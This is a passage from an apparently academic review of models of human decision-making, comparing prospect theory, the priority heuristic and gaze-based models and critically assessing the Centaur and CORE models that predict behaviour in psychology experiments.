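| Between a payoff and its own probability | 50% | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same feature, other gamble | 25% | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Any other move | 0% | 0% | 43% | 20% |

The heuristic's predictions were closer to the real moves than those of weighting and adding on the first three rows, and on the other problems too. This supports the heuristic less than it seems to, because seven of its eight predicted moves come from the assumed reading phase, and any other simple rule could assume the same phase. Also, a fifth of the real moves were of a kind neither model predicts.

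The number of look-ups was evidence against the heuristic, which predicts 10 when the first step decides the choice, 12 when the second does and 14 when the third does. People averaged 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9, so the number fell slightly instead of rising.

In a second experiment, 40 students were given 48 problems on which CPT and the heuristic predicted opposite choices. CPT correctly predicted 75% of choices when one gamble's expected value was five or six times the other's, but the heuristic correctly predicted 62% when the expected values were closer. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people make trade-offs in easy problems and switch to the heuristic in difficult ones.

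A single strategy could explain the choices. In the gain problems, the heuristic always favoured the gamble more likely to pay. Someone with a strongly curved utility function would also prefer that gamble when the average payoffs are similar, and would give it up when the other gamble pays five times as much on average. The search data are better evidence that people switched strategies, because they moved within gambles somewhat less in the difficult problems, although the boxes they opened most were the same in both kinds of problem.

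The screen layout probably also affected these results. Johnson and colleagues drew a line between the two gambles, which may have encouraged people to study one at a time. On an index where positive values mean that people search mostly within gambles, their data score 5.1 for problems that the first step decides, compared with 0.87 in the first experiment by Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues. Random clicking would score 0.54.

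Eye tracking is a useful check because it doesn't require people to open boxes. Glöckner and Herbold (2008), in *Information Processing in Decisions under Risk*, recorded eye movements and decision times while people made 40 choices between gambles with two outcomes each. All their measures conflicted with the priority heuristic. CPT predicted the choice rates well, so the choices alone gave little reason to doubt it, but the process data did not suggest that people were deliberately calculating weighted sums.

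Glöckner and Herbold thought two other kinds of model fitted the process data better. In decision field theory, attention moves back and forth and evidence builds up until it favours one gamble strongly enough. In parallel constraint satisfaction models, gambles and outcomes form a network in which they strengthen or suppress one another until one gamble dominates. Both rely partly on automatic processes, so people could combine payoffs and probabilities without conscious arithmetic.

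### Do people multiply?

Someone who followed CPT's formula literally would look back and forth between one gamble's payoff and its probability, then do the same for the other gamble. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015) looked for this pattern in 48 people. Each choice was between two gambles with a single prize each, such as a 50% chance of £200 or a 40% chance of £500, so the screen showed only four numbers.

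People shifted their gaze within a gamble 61% of the time, well short of what literal calculation implies. They chose in 2.8 seconds on average, with a median of 7.5 fixations of about a quarter of a second each. They looked at all four numbers about equally often. This is a problem for the priority heuristic, which decides all these choices on the chance of winning nothing and so gives people no reason to look at the prizes again.

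Decision times were also hard to reconcile with multiplication, which should take about the same time whatever the numbers are. People made 24% fewer fixations when the two probabilities were furthest apart than when they were closest. The difference in prizes had no significant effect. It should have had one if people multiply quickly and then take longer to compare two similar totals, which is how a defender of CPT could explain the effect of the probabilities.

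Another argument from Stewart and colleagues seems weaker. People had typically seen all four numbers only after slightly more than half of their fixations, so they couldn't have been comparing expected values before then. Their eye movements were much the same in the second half, which suggests that they weren't comparing expected values then either. But a person needs only two numbers to work out what one gamble is worth, so they could do this for the first gamble before looking at the second.

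They also tried to predict each choice. A model that always guessed the safer gamble was right 51.4% of the time. A statistical model that used all four numbers and their products was right 69.5% of the time, and one that left out the product of each gamble's prize and probability was right 69.3% of the time. These choices therefore contain almost no evidence that people multiply. That doesn't show that people add instead, because adding can give nearly the same results as multiplying, as it did for Dawes's ellipses.

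A model that used the last place a person looked, but none of the payoffs or probabilities, predicted the choice 67.3% of the time. Stewart and colleagues found that eye movements and the numbers on the screen contributed mostly independently to predicting choices. Of the models they considered, decision by sampling, which Stewart had helped to develop, matched most of the eye movements, though it too predicted a more complicated pattern than they found. On the CPC18 problems, decision by sampling had more than twice the error of CPT with an error rule. So a model that better matches how people look doesn't always predict their choices better.

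### What CPT's parameters reflect

Even if nobody follows CPT's formula, its parameters may still reflect something about how people decide. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*. They had 90 people choose between gambles in 91 problems, then do so again about three weeks later. They estimated each person's CPT parameters from the choices and used Mouselab to measure how long the person looked at each kind of information.

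People whose choices implied stronger loss aversion spent more time on losses relative to gains (a correlation of 0.31). People who spent longer on payoffs were more sensitive to differences in payoff (0.25), and those who spent longer on probabilities had decision weights that followed the probabilities more closely (0.26). The last two correlations changed little when the researchers accounted for each person's total time, which is some evidence that they don't just reflect how careful people were.

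These correlations are modest, partly because the measures are noisy. The correlation between the two sessions was only 0.38 for loss aversion and 0.36 for relative attention to losses. The standard correction for unreliable measures would raise the 0.31 correlation to nearly 0.6, so the true connection may be much stronger than reported.

In a second experiment, the researchers directed people's attention towards losses or gains, and the estimated loss aversion changed, so attention is part of the cause. But Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues say that these links don't make CPT a process model, because it still doesn't describe the calculations people make.

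Simulations show that CPT can summarise choices made by a process it doesn't describe. Suppose someone ignores probabilities and always takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better. Raising the chance of winning from 60% to 90% doesn't change this person's choice, so a researcher who fits CPT will get a weighting function that is nearly flat between those values. The researcher might conclude that the person distorts probabilities, when the person never used them. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues mention simulations in which several heuristics produced different weighting functions, depending on how much each heuristic used probabilities.

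In *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling*, Zilker and Pachur also simulated choices from a model in which people pay more attention to either the safe or the risky option, then fitted cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to those choices. The attentional bias showed up as distorted probability weights, although the model that generated the choices has no probability weighting function.

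### Choice, time and gaze in one model

The model that Zilker and Pachur used, the attentional drift diffusion model, is an attempt to explain choices, decision times and gaze together. Evidence for one option over the other builds up until it reaches a limit, and it builds up faster for the option the person is looking at. While the person looks at option A, the evidence for A changes at each moment by

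d × (V_A − θV_B) + noise

where V is the worth of each option, d sets the speed, and θ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of the option that the person isn't looking at. While the person looks at B, the change is d × (θV_A − V_B) + noise.

Suppose a sure amount is worth 3 to someone, a gamble is worth 2.9, and θ is 0.7. If we leave out d and the noise, each moment spent looking at the sure amount adds 0.97 to the evidence for it, and each moment looking at the gamble subtracts 0.80. The person tends to choose the sure amount if they divide their time equally, but tends to choose the gamble if they look at it 60% of the time, even though it is worth less to them. Decisions take longer when the options are close in value, because the evidence drifts more slowly towards either limit.

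Krajbich and colleagues tested a model of this kind on choices between snacks and found that it could predict both choices and decision times. Such a model is easier to prove wrong than one that predicts only choices, because the same few parameters have to account for several kinds of data. But it takes the value of each option, V, as given. To apply it to gambles, a researcher has to calculate V separately, perhaps using expected value or even CPT. A good fit would then support the model's account of how people turn values into choices more than any account of how they arrive at those values.

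Adding gaze to a model is worthwhile only if gaze contains information that the payoffs and probabilities don't, and it seems to contain a good deal. In *Individual and contextual effects of attention in risky choice* (2024), Hirmas, Engelmann and van der Weele found that differences between people and between situations explained only 20% of the variation in attention.

It is harder to tell whether looking at an option makes people choose it. In many experiments, people look more and more at the option they are about to choose, and some researchers have taken this to mean that looking and liking reinforce each other. Stewart and colleagues point out that the pattern can appear even if people look at random. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until there have been five more heads than tails, or five more tails than heads. If the tosses stop with more heads, the last few must have been mostly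 heads, so a plot working backwards from the end will show a growing bias towards heads even though the coin is fair.

Experiments that steer people's gaze avoid this difficulty. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) steered gaze in two experiments with 217 people, using a prompt that depended on where each person was looking. When gaze was biased towards the risky option, people valued a sure 100 points the same as a 50% chance of 266. When it was biased towards the safe option, they needed a 50% chance of 283. A prize of 200 would have made the two options equal on average. Steering gaze towards the risky option rather than the safe one therefore reduced the extra prize people required from 83 points to 66, which left most of their caution in place.

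### Do people sample outcomes?

Eye movements provide only weak evidence on whether people imagine outcomes, as BEAST assumes, or recall similar situations, as its developers suggest. If people looked at each payoff as they imagined it, and imagined likely outcomes more often, they would look more at more probable payoffs. Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, found that attention to an outcome rises with its probability. Stewart and colleagues did not find that looks at a prize increase in proportion to its probability, though their gambles each had only one prize.

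Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret. Someone who weights payoffs by their probabilities might also look longer at the likely ones, and a person can imagine winning 4 without looking at the number. Where people look on a screen is even weaker evidence of which past experiences they recall.

Decision times give a clearer reason for doubt. In BEAST, each simulated person imagines a fixed number of outcomes, so the model taken literally doesn't explain why close choices take longer. Its developers could fix this by having each simulated person keep imagining outcomes until one gamble is far enough ahead, as in the models where evidence builds up. That would also change the predicted choices, so they would need to check whether the new version predicts as well as the original.

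### What a look can mean

Researchers often assume that people look most at the information that matters most to them. In the second experiment by Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, the maximum payoffs accounted for 34% of look-ups and the minimum payoffs for 18%. But the researchers tested four rules that start with the maximum, and none predicted choices better than chance, either in their first experiment or in the 260 older problems.

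Look-ups seemed instead to depend on how much the two payoffs being compared differed. The more the maximum payoffs differed relative to the minimum payoffs, the more often people looked at the maximums (a correlation of 0.49 across problems). Memory may explain this. Two losses of around 800 are easy to remember as one number, while losses of 800 and 1,200 have to be remembered separately, and a person who forgets one has to look again.

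How people appear to search also depends on the method used to record them. Each look in Mouselab takes some effort, so people could search differently than they would on an open page. In their reply, Brandstätter and colleagues note that people appear to compare feature by feature most often when they think aloud, less often when an eye tracker records them, and least often in Mouselab. They cite a study by Russo and Dosher that found such comparisons in about half of eye-movement patterns but in more than two thirds of spoken reports.

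Averages can also hide differences between people. Brandstätter and colleagues cite an early study in which four participants searched gamble by gamble and two searched feature by feature. Averaging their moves would suggest a mixed strategy that none of them may have used. Stewart and colleagues' figure of 61% could hide a similar split, since their participants ranged from never taking the riskier gamble to taking it 89% of the time. Researchers could test this by classifying each person by how they search in one set of problems, then checking whether the matching model predicts that person's choices in another set better than rival models do.

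## Does a language model trained on psychology experiments behave like a person?

Each model so far covers one kind of decision, usually a choice between gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many kinds with one model, Centaur. It predicts what people do in any experiment that a researcher can write out as text.

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained to predict the next piece of text. Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 experiments by hand into a collection called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, the options, the keys the person pressed and any feedback. In one sample transcript, the participant chooses a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4.

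The team then fine-tuned Llama, which means they trained it further on this narrower material. They counted only its errors in predicting the keys people pressed and ignored the rest of the text. They also kept Llama's own weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer. If X is a layer's input and W its table of weights, the layer's output changes from XW to

XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the size of the correction, L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million weights, but L₁ and L₂ together have 128,000. Across the whole model, the corrections add 0.15% to the number of parameters, so most of what Centaur contains about language and the world comes from Llama.

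### New people, new stories and new tasks

The team held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that differ from those in Psych-101. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
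| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

When tested on people whose data it wasn't trained on, Centaur typically gave a 64% probability to the key the person pressed, while the psychological models gave it 57%. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one of the experiments where it was compared with a psychological model.

This comparison somewhat favours Centaur. The team fitted each psychological model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur can pick up a person's habits from earlier in the transcript. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each person and then predict that person's other choices.

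The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The player then picks an alien on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 contains this version but not one with magic carpets. Centaur also predicted people's choices well in the magic-carpet version, which a model that had only memorised what people do with spaceships would have failed to do.

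The result with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks because the psychological model was a weak comparison. Its parameters came from a task with two machines, and guessing among three options would already score 1.10. The logic problems had no psychological model for comparison, and Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of only about 19%.

The improvement over Llama does seem to come from the human data. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions or reasoning predicted people no better than the original. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection called Psych-201 and found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Centaur was an exception, and it also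 improved on tasks outside its training data.

### Response times and brain scans

People tend to take longer over a choice when Centaur's prediction is less certain. A regression that included this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using that of the psychological models. These figures include baseline differences that the regression estimates separately, so uncertainty alone explains less of the variation.

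In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that Centaur's uncertainty is just a summary of its predicted choice probabilities. Any model that predicted choices perfectly would do equally well on this test, whatever process it used. Centaur's computing time depends on the hardware, not on how hard a person finds the choice. The result is therefore further evidence that Centaur predicts choices well, but Centaur makes no prediction about how long the steps of a decision take.

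Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted the region's activity from the numbers inside Centaur, and tested it on scans they had left out. Centaur's internal numbers predicted brain activity better than Llama's. In a second study, in which five people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

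Orr and colleagues reply in *Not Even Wrong* that a brain and a model doing the same task must both contain information about the task. A researcher who fits a separate regression for every person and brain region can detect this shared information even if the brain and the model process it in completely different ways. In Marr's terms, the scans are evidence about what the brain and the model compute, not about the procedure they use.

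### A readable theory

The Centaur team see the model partly as a tool for finding simpler theories, and they tried using it this way on an experiment about product ratings. Participants saw whether each of four experts had rated each of two products positively, then chose one of the products. They were told that the experts were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable.

The team prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. Written as a formula, this explanation scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The team then used Centaur for regret minimisation, as Agrawal and colleagues had used their network on the Moral Machine, by examining the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula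 missed. In those cases, people had followed a better expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert, which scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine these two rules of thumb and do not use a weighted sum of the ratings. But their final formula is a weighted sum. They represented counting by giving each expert a weight of 1, and following the best expert by weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If a person gives a share s to the second rule, the average weights are

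1, 1 − 0.5s, 1 − 0.75s and 1 − 0.875s

With s = 0.3, for example, the relative weights are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74. The weighted sum that the team rejected used the experts' reliabilities as weights, which are 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 when scaled so that the first is 1. The new formula did better because s can differ from person to person, while the older model's relative weights were the same for everyone. Centaur helped the team find a better formula, but the choices can't show whether people mix two rules or add up ratings with their own weights, because both descriptions make identical predictions.

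### Predicting the next choice or making all of them

All the scores in the table are for one-step prediction, in which Centaur predicts each choice from a transcript that includes the person's real earlier choices. In a free-running simulation, the model makes every choice itself, and the transcript includes only the model's earlier choices. A model can be good at one-step prediction and still do badly in a free-running simulation.

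Suppose a woman plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after round 50. She starts on the better machine and switches once, five rounds after the swap. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of her 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to play the game, it never switches, so it would win 50 times on average, no better than choosing at random, while she would average 77 wins.

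A looser rule that repeats the last choice 99% of the time would score about 0.06 at predicting her choices, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). If it generated its own choices, it would also switch about once in 100 rounds, as she did. But it ignores the payouts, so the switch could come at any point. A good simulation has to reproduce what makes people switch as well as how often they do it.

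Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in three tasks. One was the horizon task, the slot machine game with either one or six free choices that Luo and colleagues studied. Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78. The team counted these scores as equivalent because the difference was reliably below 3 points. That is a generous margin. In *S1CogBench*, random choice in the horizon task earned 50.0 points and the best open model earned 56.2. If the two studies' scores are comparable, the range within 3 points of the human average covers nearly all the scores between those two.

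The other two simulations are more informative. In the two-step task, some people repeat whichever first choice led to treasure, while others consider how they reached it. For example, if a spaceship lands on a planet it rarely goes to and the player finds treasure there, a player who plans ahead will pick the other spaceship next time, because it usually goes to that planet. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of them, as the real players did. In the third task, players predicted moves in economic games. Centaur correctly predicted human players' moves 64% of the time and an artificial agent's 35% of the time. People in the original study also found the agent harder to predict.

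### Where the simulations go wrong

Namazova and colleagues compared one-step prediction with free-running simulation in three tasks. The first was the slot machine game from the example, with a swap after round 50. They had no human data for this version, so they generated choices from a standard learning rule,

V ← V + a(r − V)

where V is the estimated value of the machine just played, r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a is the learning rate, which they set at 0.5. One loss cuts a value of 0.8 to 0.4 and a second cuts it to 0.2, so the rule soon starts to favour the other machine.

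Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. When it generated its own choices, however, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it played the same machine almost throughout, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random. Llama's simulated choices were closer to the learning rule's than Centaur's were. One plausible reason is that people often repeat their choices, so fine-tuning on human data makes a model rely more on the player's last choice. This improves predictions when the earlier choices are a real person's, but a model generating its own choices ends up repeating them.

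This experiment shows that fine-tuning can improve a model's predictions while making its simulations worse. It doesn't directly show how much Centaur differs from people, because the benchmark was a formula.

The second task was the horizon task, this time with human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and they choose the better machine more often as a long game goes on. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a model built on the learning rule, but its simulated choices showed neither pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Centaur team's own simulation, since a model can earn about as much as people do and explore about as much overall without exploring more in longer games.

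*S1CogBench* provides an independent check, but it tested Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur that its developers say generalises less well. Minitaur predicted choices in the horizon task almost as well as the fitted learning rule, scoring 0.409 against 0.400 (lower is better). At the first free choice, people picked the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often in long games than in short ones. Minitaur and seven other models predicted differences of between −0.5 and 2.6 points, even when given people's actual earlier choices. The comparison used only six people. Still, the learning rule predicted choices better than all eight models, although it doesn't account for how many choices remain. A model can therefore predict these choices well overall while missing the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

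Namazova and colleagues' third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Players match cards by colour, shape or number, and use feedback to work out which rule is correct. The rule changes without warning. Centaur did worse than a specialised learning model at both prediction and simulation. It was far more likely than people to keep using an old rule after negative feedback, and to abandon a correct one after positive feedback.

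Minitaur did poorly on this test too, with 28% of its choices correct, compared with 50% for people and 25% for guessing. Claude models that reason before answering got about 65% right on a small sample, so the task can be done in text form. In another game where the better machine changes, Minitaur chose the same machine on all 800 trials. Part of that failure comes from the benchmark, which always took the more likely option. Minitaur's probability for that machine varied between 56% and 93%, but it never fell low enough to change the choice.

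### What the critics want instead

In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) welcome Psych-101 but argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail. The magic carpet experiment was a fairly severe test of whether Centaur had memorised a story, but not of any theory about how people decide. Reproducing the horizon effect is closer to the kind of test the critics have in mind, because a model that ignores how many choices remain can't do it.

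Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur lacks basic human limits, and they report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when they change an experiment slightly or give absurd instructions. People can hold only about three or four items in mind, while Centaur can access a transcript of roughly 32,000 word fragments. It can learn from the memory experiments in Psych-101 that people make more mistakes with longer lists, but it learns this as a pattern in transcripts, and nothing in the model forces it to forget. That pattern may no longer hold when an experiment changes, whereas a real limit on memory would still apply.

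Their last objection is that psychologists would learn little even if Centaur passed every such test, because predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could probably learn either pattern if the data contained it. They suspect that Centaur has very low restrictiveness, in the sense used earlier. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning Llama on data from invented participants who remember long lists better, and comparing its accuracy on them with its accuracy on real people.

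Their paper takes its title from a related complaint, that a failure by Centaur would not have refuted any psychological claim. If its predictions had been no better than chance, the cause might have been the transcripts, the fine-tuning, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. They also note that people never did the experiments in the form Centaur receives. A participant sees a coloured shape and has to react quickly, while Centaur processes a sentence about the colour. Giving people the text version would show how much this difference matters.

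Orr and colleagues' objection to Centaur's size is less convincing. They point out that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. But fine-tuning adjusted only about ten per choice, and a model that had merely memorised its training data would have done badly when tested on new people. They also suggest that a much smaller model might do as well, and Oh and Gobet have since trained models with as few as 135 million parameters on the same data.

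Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from humanlike behaviour that a model works as people do. They propose a score for cognitive plausibility that combines how closely a model's mechanisms match psychological theory, how many abilities it covers and how well it matches human performance. For the two-step task, Centaur got 0.17, 0.37 and 0.96 on these, and the first counts for half of the total:

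0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Centaur gets a low mark for mechanism because it meets only one of four requirements, keeping information available during the task. It fails the requirement for gradual learning because its weights don't change during the task. But a network can learn from feedback without changing its weights, as Luo and colleagues' networks did by updating a small memory. The requirements also come from existing theories of how people do the task, so the low mark is evidence that Centaur differs from people only if those theories are right.

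Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur with ordinary language models that could look up information about the two-step task. Five such systems had estimated scores of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. But the information included rewards for the current trial, which a player wouldn't know when choosing. When the researchers removed it from two of the systems, the scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. They had also estimated probabilities by repeating each question 150 times at a setting meant to produce the same answer every time. They accept that their scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a model without fine-tuning can do what Centaur does, though the philosophical argument doesn't depend on it.

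Centaur's developers accept much of the criticism about explanation. The original paper describes turning the model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. In *MIDAS*, a later research proposal, Binz contrasts models that explain behaviour with a black box that is useful but "not explanatory in itself". The developers and their critics still disagree about whether a black box is a good place to start. The developers think it can reveal which behaviour a theory still misses, as in the study of product ratings. Orr and colleagues think a theory has to begin with mechanisms, and recommend using Centaur only for practical forecasting.

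### A model made of psychological principles

In October 2026, Binz and his colleague Eric Schulz introduced a new model, CORE, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur, and no prior training on ordinary text. A program converts each transcript into phonemes, the sounds that make up speech, and CORE processes them one at a time through six layers of memory.

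Each layer stores its memory in a table of numbers, H. When a new input x arrives, the layer updates H and then looks something up:

v = x − H_old diag(α) k

H_new = H_old diag(α) + diag(β) v kᵀ

y = H_new q

The key k sets where in the table the layer stores something, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content it keeps. The first line computes the prediction error v by comparing the input with what the memory already predicts for that key. The second line stores this error, scaled by a learning rate β. The third line uses a query q to retrieve whatever the layer stored under similar keys. The layer adds the result, y, to its input and passes the sum to the next layer.

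If the memory is a single number and the key is 1, the first two lines become

H_new = αH_old + β(x − αH_old)

With no forgetting (α = 1), this is the learning rule that Namazova and colleagues used for their slot machines. If β is 0.5, for example, a stored value of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after a loss. Unlike the older rule, which has one fixed learning rate, CORE calculates new values of α, β, k and q for every input, using weights it has learned from the data.

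Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, and tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions of the same experiments. They also removed or replaced parts of the model one at a time. The transformer in the table below is the standard kind of network behind language models such as Llama.

| Model | Total prediction loss | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 |
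| CORE storing raw inputs, not prediction errors | 266,995 | 0.45 |
| CORE using word fragments, not phonemes | 269,586 | 0.45 |
| CORE without forgetting | 276,055 | 0.46 |
| Small transformer trained on the same choices | 329,043 | 0.55 |
| CORE with one layer | 361,488 | 0.60 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 |

CORE predicted better than the transformer in all 62 studies the experiments came from, and better than Centaur in 47.

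The comparison with Centaur isn't a fair test of the two designs, because the training data don't appear to match. CORE learned from the same experiments it was tested on, in transcripts that AI systems had rewritten. Centaur learned from Psych-101, whose transcripts were different, and the paper doesn't describe retraining it on the rewritten ones. The transcript format was new to Centaur, and some of the experiments probably were too.

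The other rows suggest that this matters a lot. The small transformer contains none of CORE's psychological principles, yet it accounts for almost half of CORE's lead over Centaur. Even the one-layer version of CORE beat Centaur, although Binz and Schulz say this version can't learn how choices lead to outcomes within an experiment. A fairer comparison would fine-tune Llama on the new transcripts, or test both models on experiments that neither was trained on.

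CORE's lead over the transformer is better evidence that its design helps, since both learned from the same choices. But most of CORE's accuracy depends on having several layers, as nearly all modern networks do. Storing prediction errors, the idea that comes most clearly from psychology, reduced the loss by less than 2%.

### Does it reproduce the effects?

Binz and Schulz also used CORE to simulate choices on its own, which answers part of the criticism of Centaur. CORE reproduced 50 (75%) of the 67 effects they selected, all of which the original studies had reported and the human data confirmed. It reproduced all 11 effects on exploration, 9 of 13 on risky choice and choices between earlier and later rewards, and 7 of 12 on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. A version of CORE without forgetting reproduced only 42 of the 67, though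 its predictions were hardly worse. These simulations therefore reveal differences between models that barely show up in one-step prediction.

A perfect score isn't a reasonable target, because some effects don't appear reliably even in human data. When the researchers drew new samples from the human participants, some of the effects that CORE had narrowly missed appeared in only 65% to 85% of those samples. But CORE had trained on data from people who showed these effects in the same experiments, so the simulations don't show that it would predict a new effect.

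The planning results show the risk of inferring a process from an effect. CORE has no planning mechanism, and Binz and Schulz cite this to explain why it missed the usual sign of planning in one version of the two-step task. But it reproduced that sign in two other versions. A model can therefore produce the sign without a planning mechanism, so finding it in people, or in Centaur's simulations, is not enough to show that they plan.

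### Do the names make it a process model?

CORE's equations describe steps in which the model stores prediction errors, lets old memories fade and retrieves what is relevant. Binz and Schulz argue that its internal quantities also behave as psychologists would expect. Learning rates tend to fall during a game, as they should when a learner becomes more certain, and memories fade faster when one game ends and another begins. The clearest example of each pattern comes from the one number out of 128 that showed it most strongly, but most of the others changed in the same direction.

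Still, discarding old payouts when a new game starts would help any network predict these transcripts, because those payouts no longer matter. The design also borrows from machine learning, including from a kind of network called a Gated Delta Network. An engineer could describe the same equations without mentioning episodic memory, and the predictions would be identical, so the psychological names add no evidence that people use these steps.

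Binz and Schulz concede that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not. The model learns how to calculate its keys, learning rates and forgetting, and no theory explains why it calculates them as it does. Binz and Schulz place CORE between a classical psychological model and a black box. That seems right, because its equations limit how information can be stored and retrieved but don't explain most of what a psychologist would want to know about a particular choice.

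CORE would become a process model if its developers claimed that people's memories work the way CORE's do. It would then make predictions that other evidence could contradict. For example, CORE's memories fade as it processes more text, and time has no effect unless the transcript mentions it. Researchers could have some people wait ten minutes between two rounds of a slot machine game, and have others spend a few seconds reading an extra paragraph. If the transcript doesn't record the wait, CORE predicts that it won't affect what people choose next.

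## Does removing information from a model show what people relied on?

The transcript of a slot machine game contains the instructions, the machines on offer, the payouts and the keys the player pressed. A model that predicts the next key press well may be using all of this, or only the earlier key presses. The rule "repeat the last choice" uses only the earlier key presses, and it predicted 98 of 99 choices in an earlier example. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because a model can use it to predict well while ignoring the task.

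Researchers use input ablation to find out what information a model uses. They remove or replace part of its input and measure how much worse it predicts. The people it predicts may use different information, so a conclusion about them needs separate evidence. For example, a model might predict players' choices almost as well without the payouts even if the players paid attention to them.

### Centaur without the task

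Two groups tested Centaur for shortcuts, each on four experiments. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task from the transcripts and kept the choices. In one experiment, people chose among 30 options, and neighboring options gave similar rewards. Xie and Zhu deleted the purpose of the game and every reward, leaving little more than the list of options and the player's choices. In another, people used several cues to judge each case and answered with one of nine numbers. The edited transcript kept the numbers but not the cues. Centaur still predicted choices better than the psychological models did. When they instead kept the task and removed the earlier choices, Centaur predicted poorly.

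Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered transcripts of the four experiments it had predicted best. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur beat the psychological models in all four experiments when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and in two of the four when only the choices remained. It always did significantly better with the original transcripts. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

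However, beating the psychological models is a weak test. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods for Liu and Ding's four experiments, and lower scores are better. The Centaur scores come from a later rerun by Oh and Gobet, whose choices-only transcripts also kept a sentence naming the possible keys.

| Experiment | Guessing | Psychological model | Centaur, full transcript | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, choices only |
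|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 options with related payouts | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judgments from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Choosing trees for two gardens | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Learning across several related tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the gardening experiment, Centaur did no better than guessing when given only the choices, but it still beat the psychological model, which did worse than guessing. In the judgment experiment, Centaur lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing without the cues. The remaining advantage may come from something as simple as tracking which of the nine numbers a person uses most.

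Deleting the instructions also leaves some of the information they contained. In the gardening experiment, the rest of the transcript shows that a player pressed J, got 0 points and would have got 50 by accepting the tree, so a reader can work out that J means "reject". Centaur had already trained on other people's sessions in the same experiments, so it may hardly have needed the instructions.

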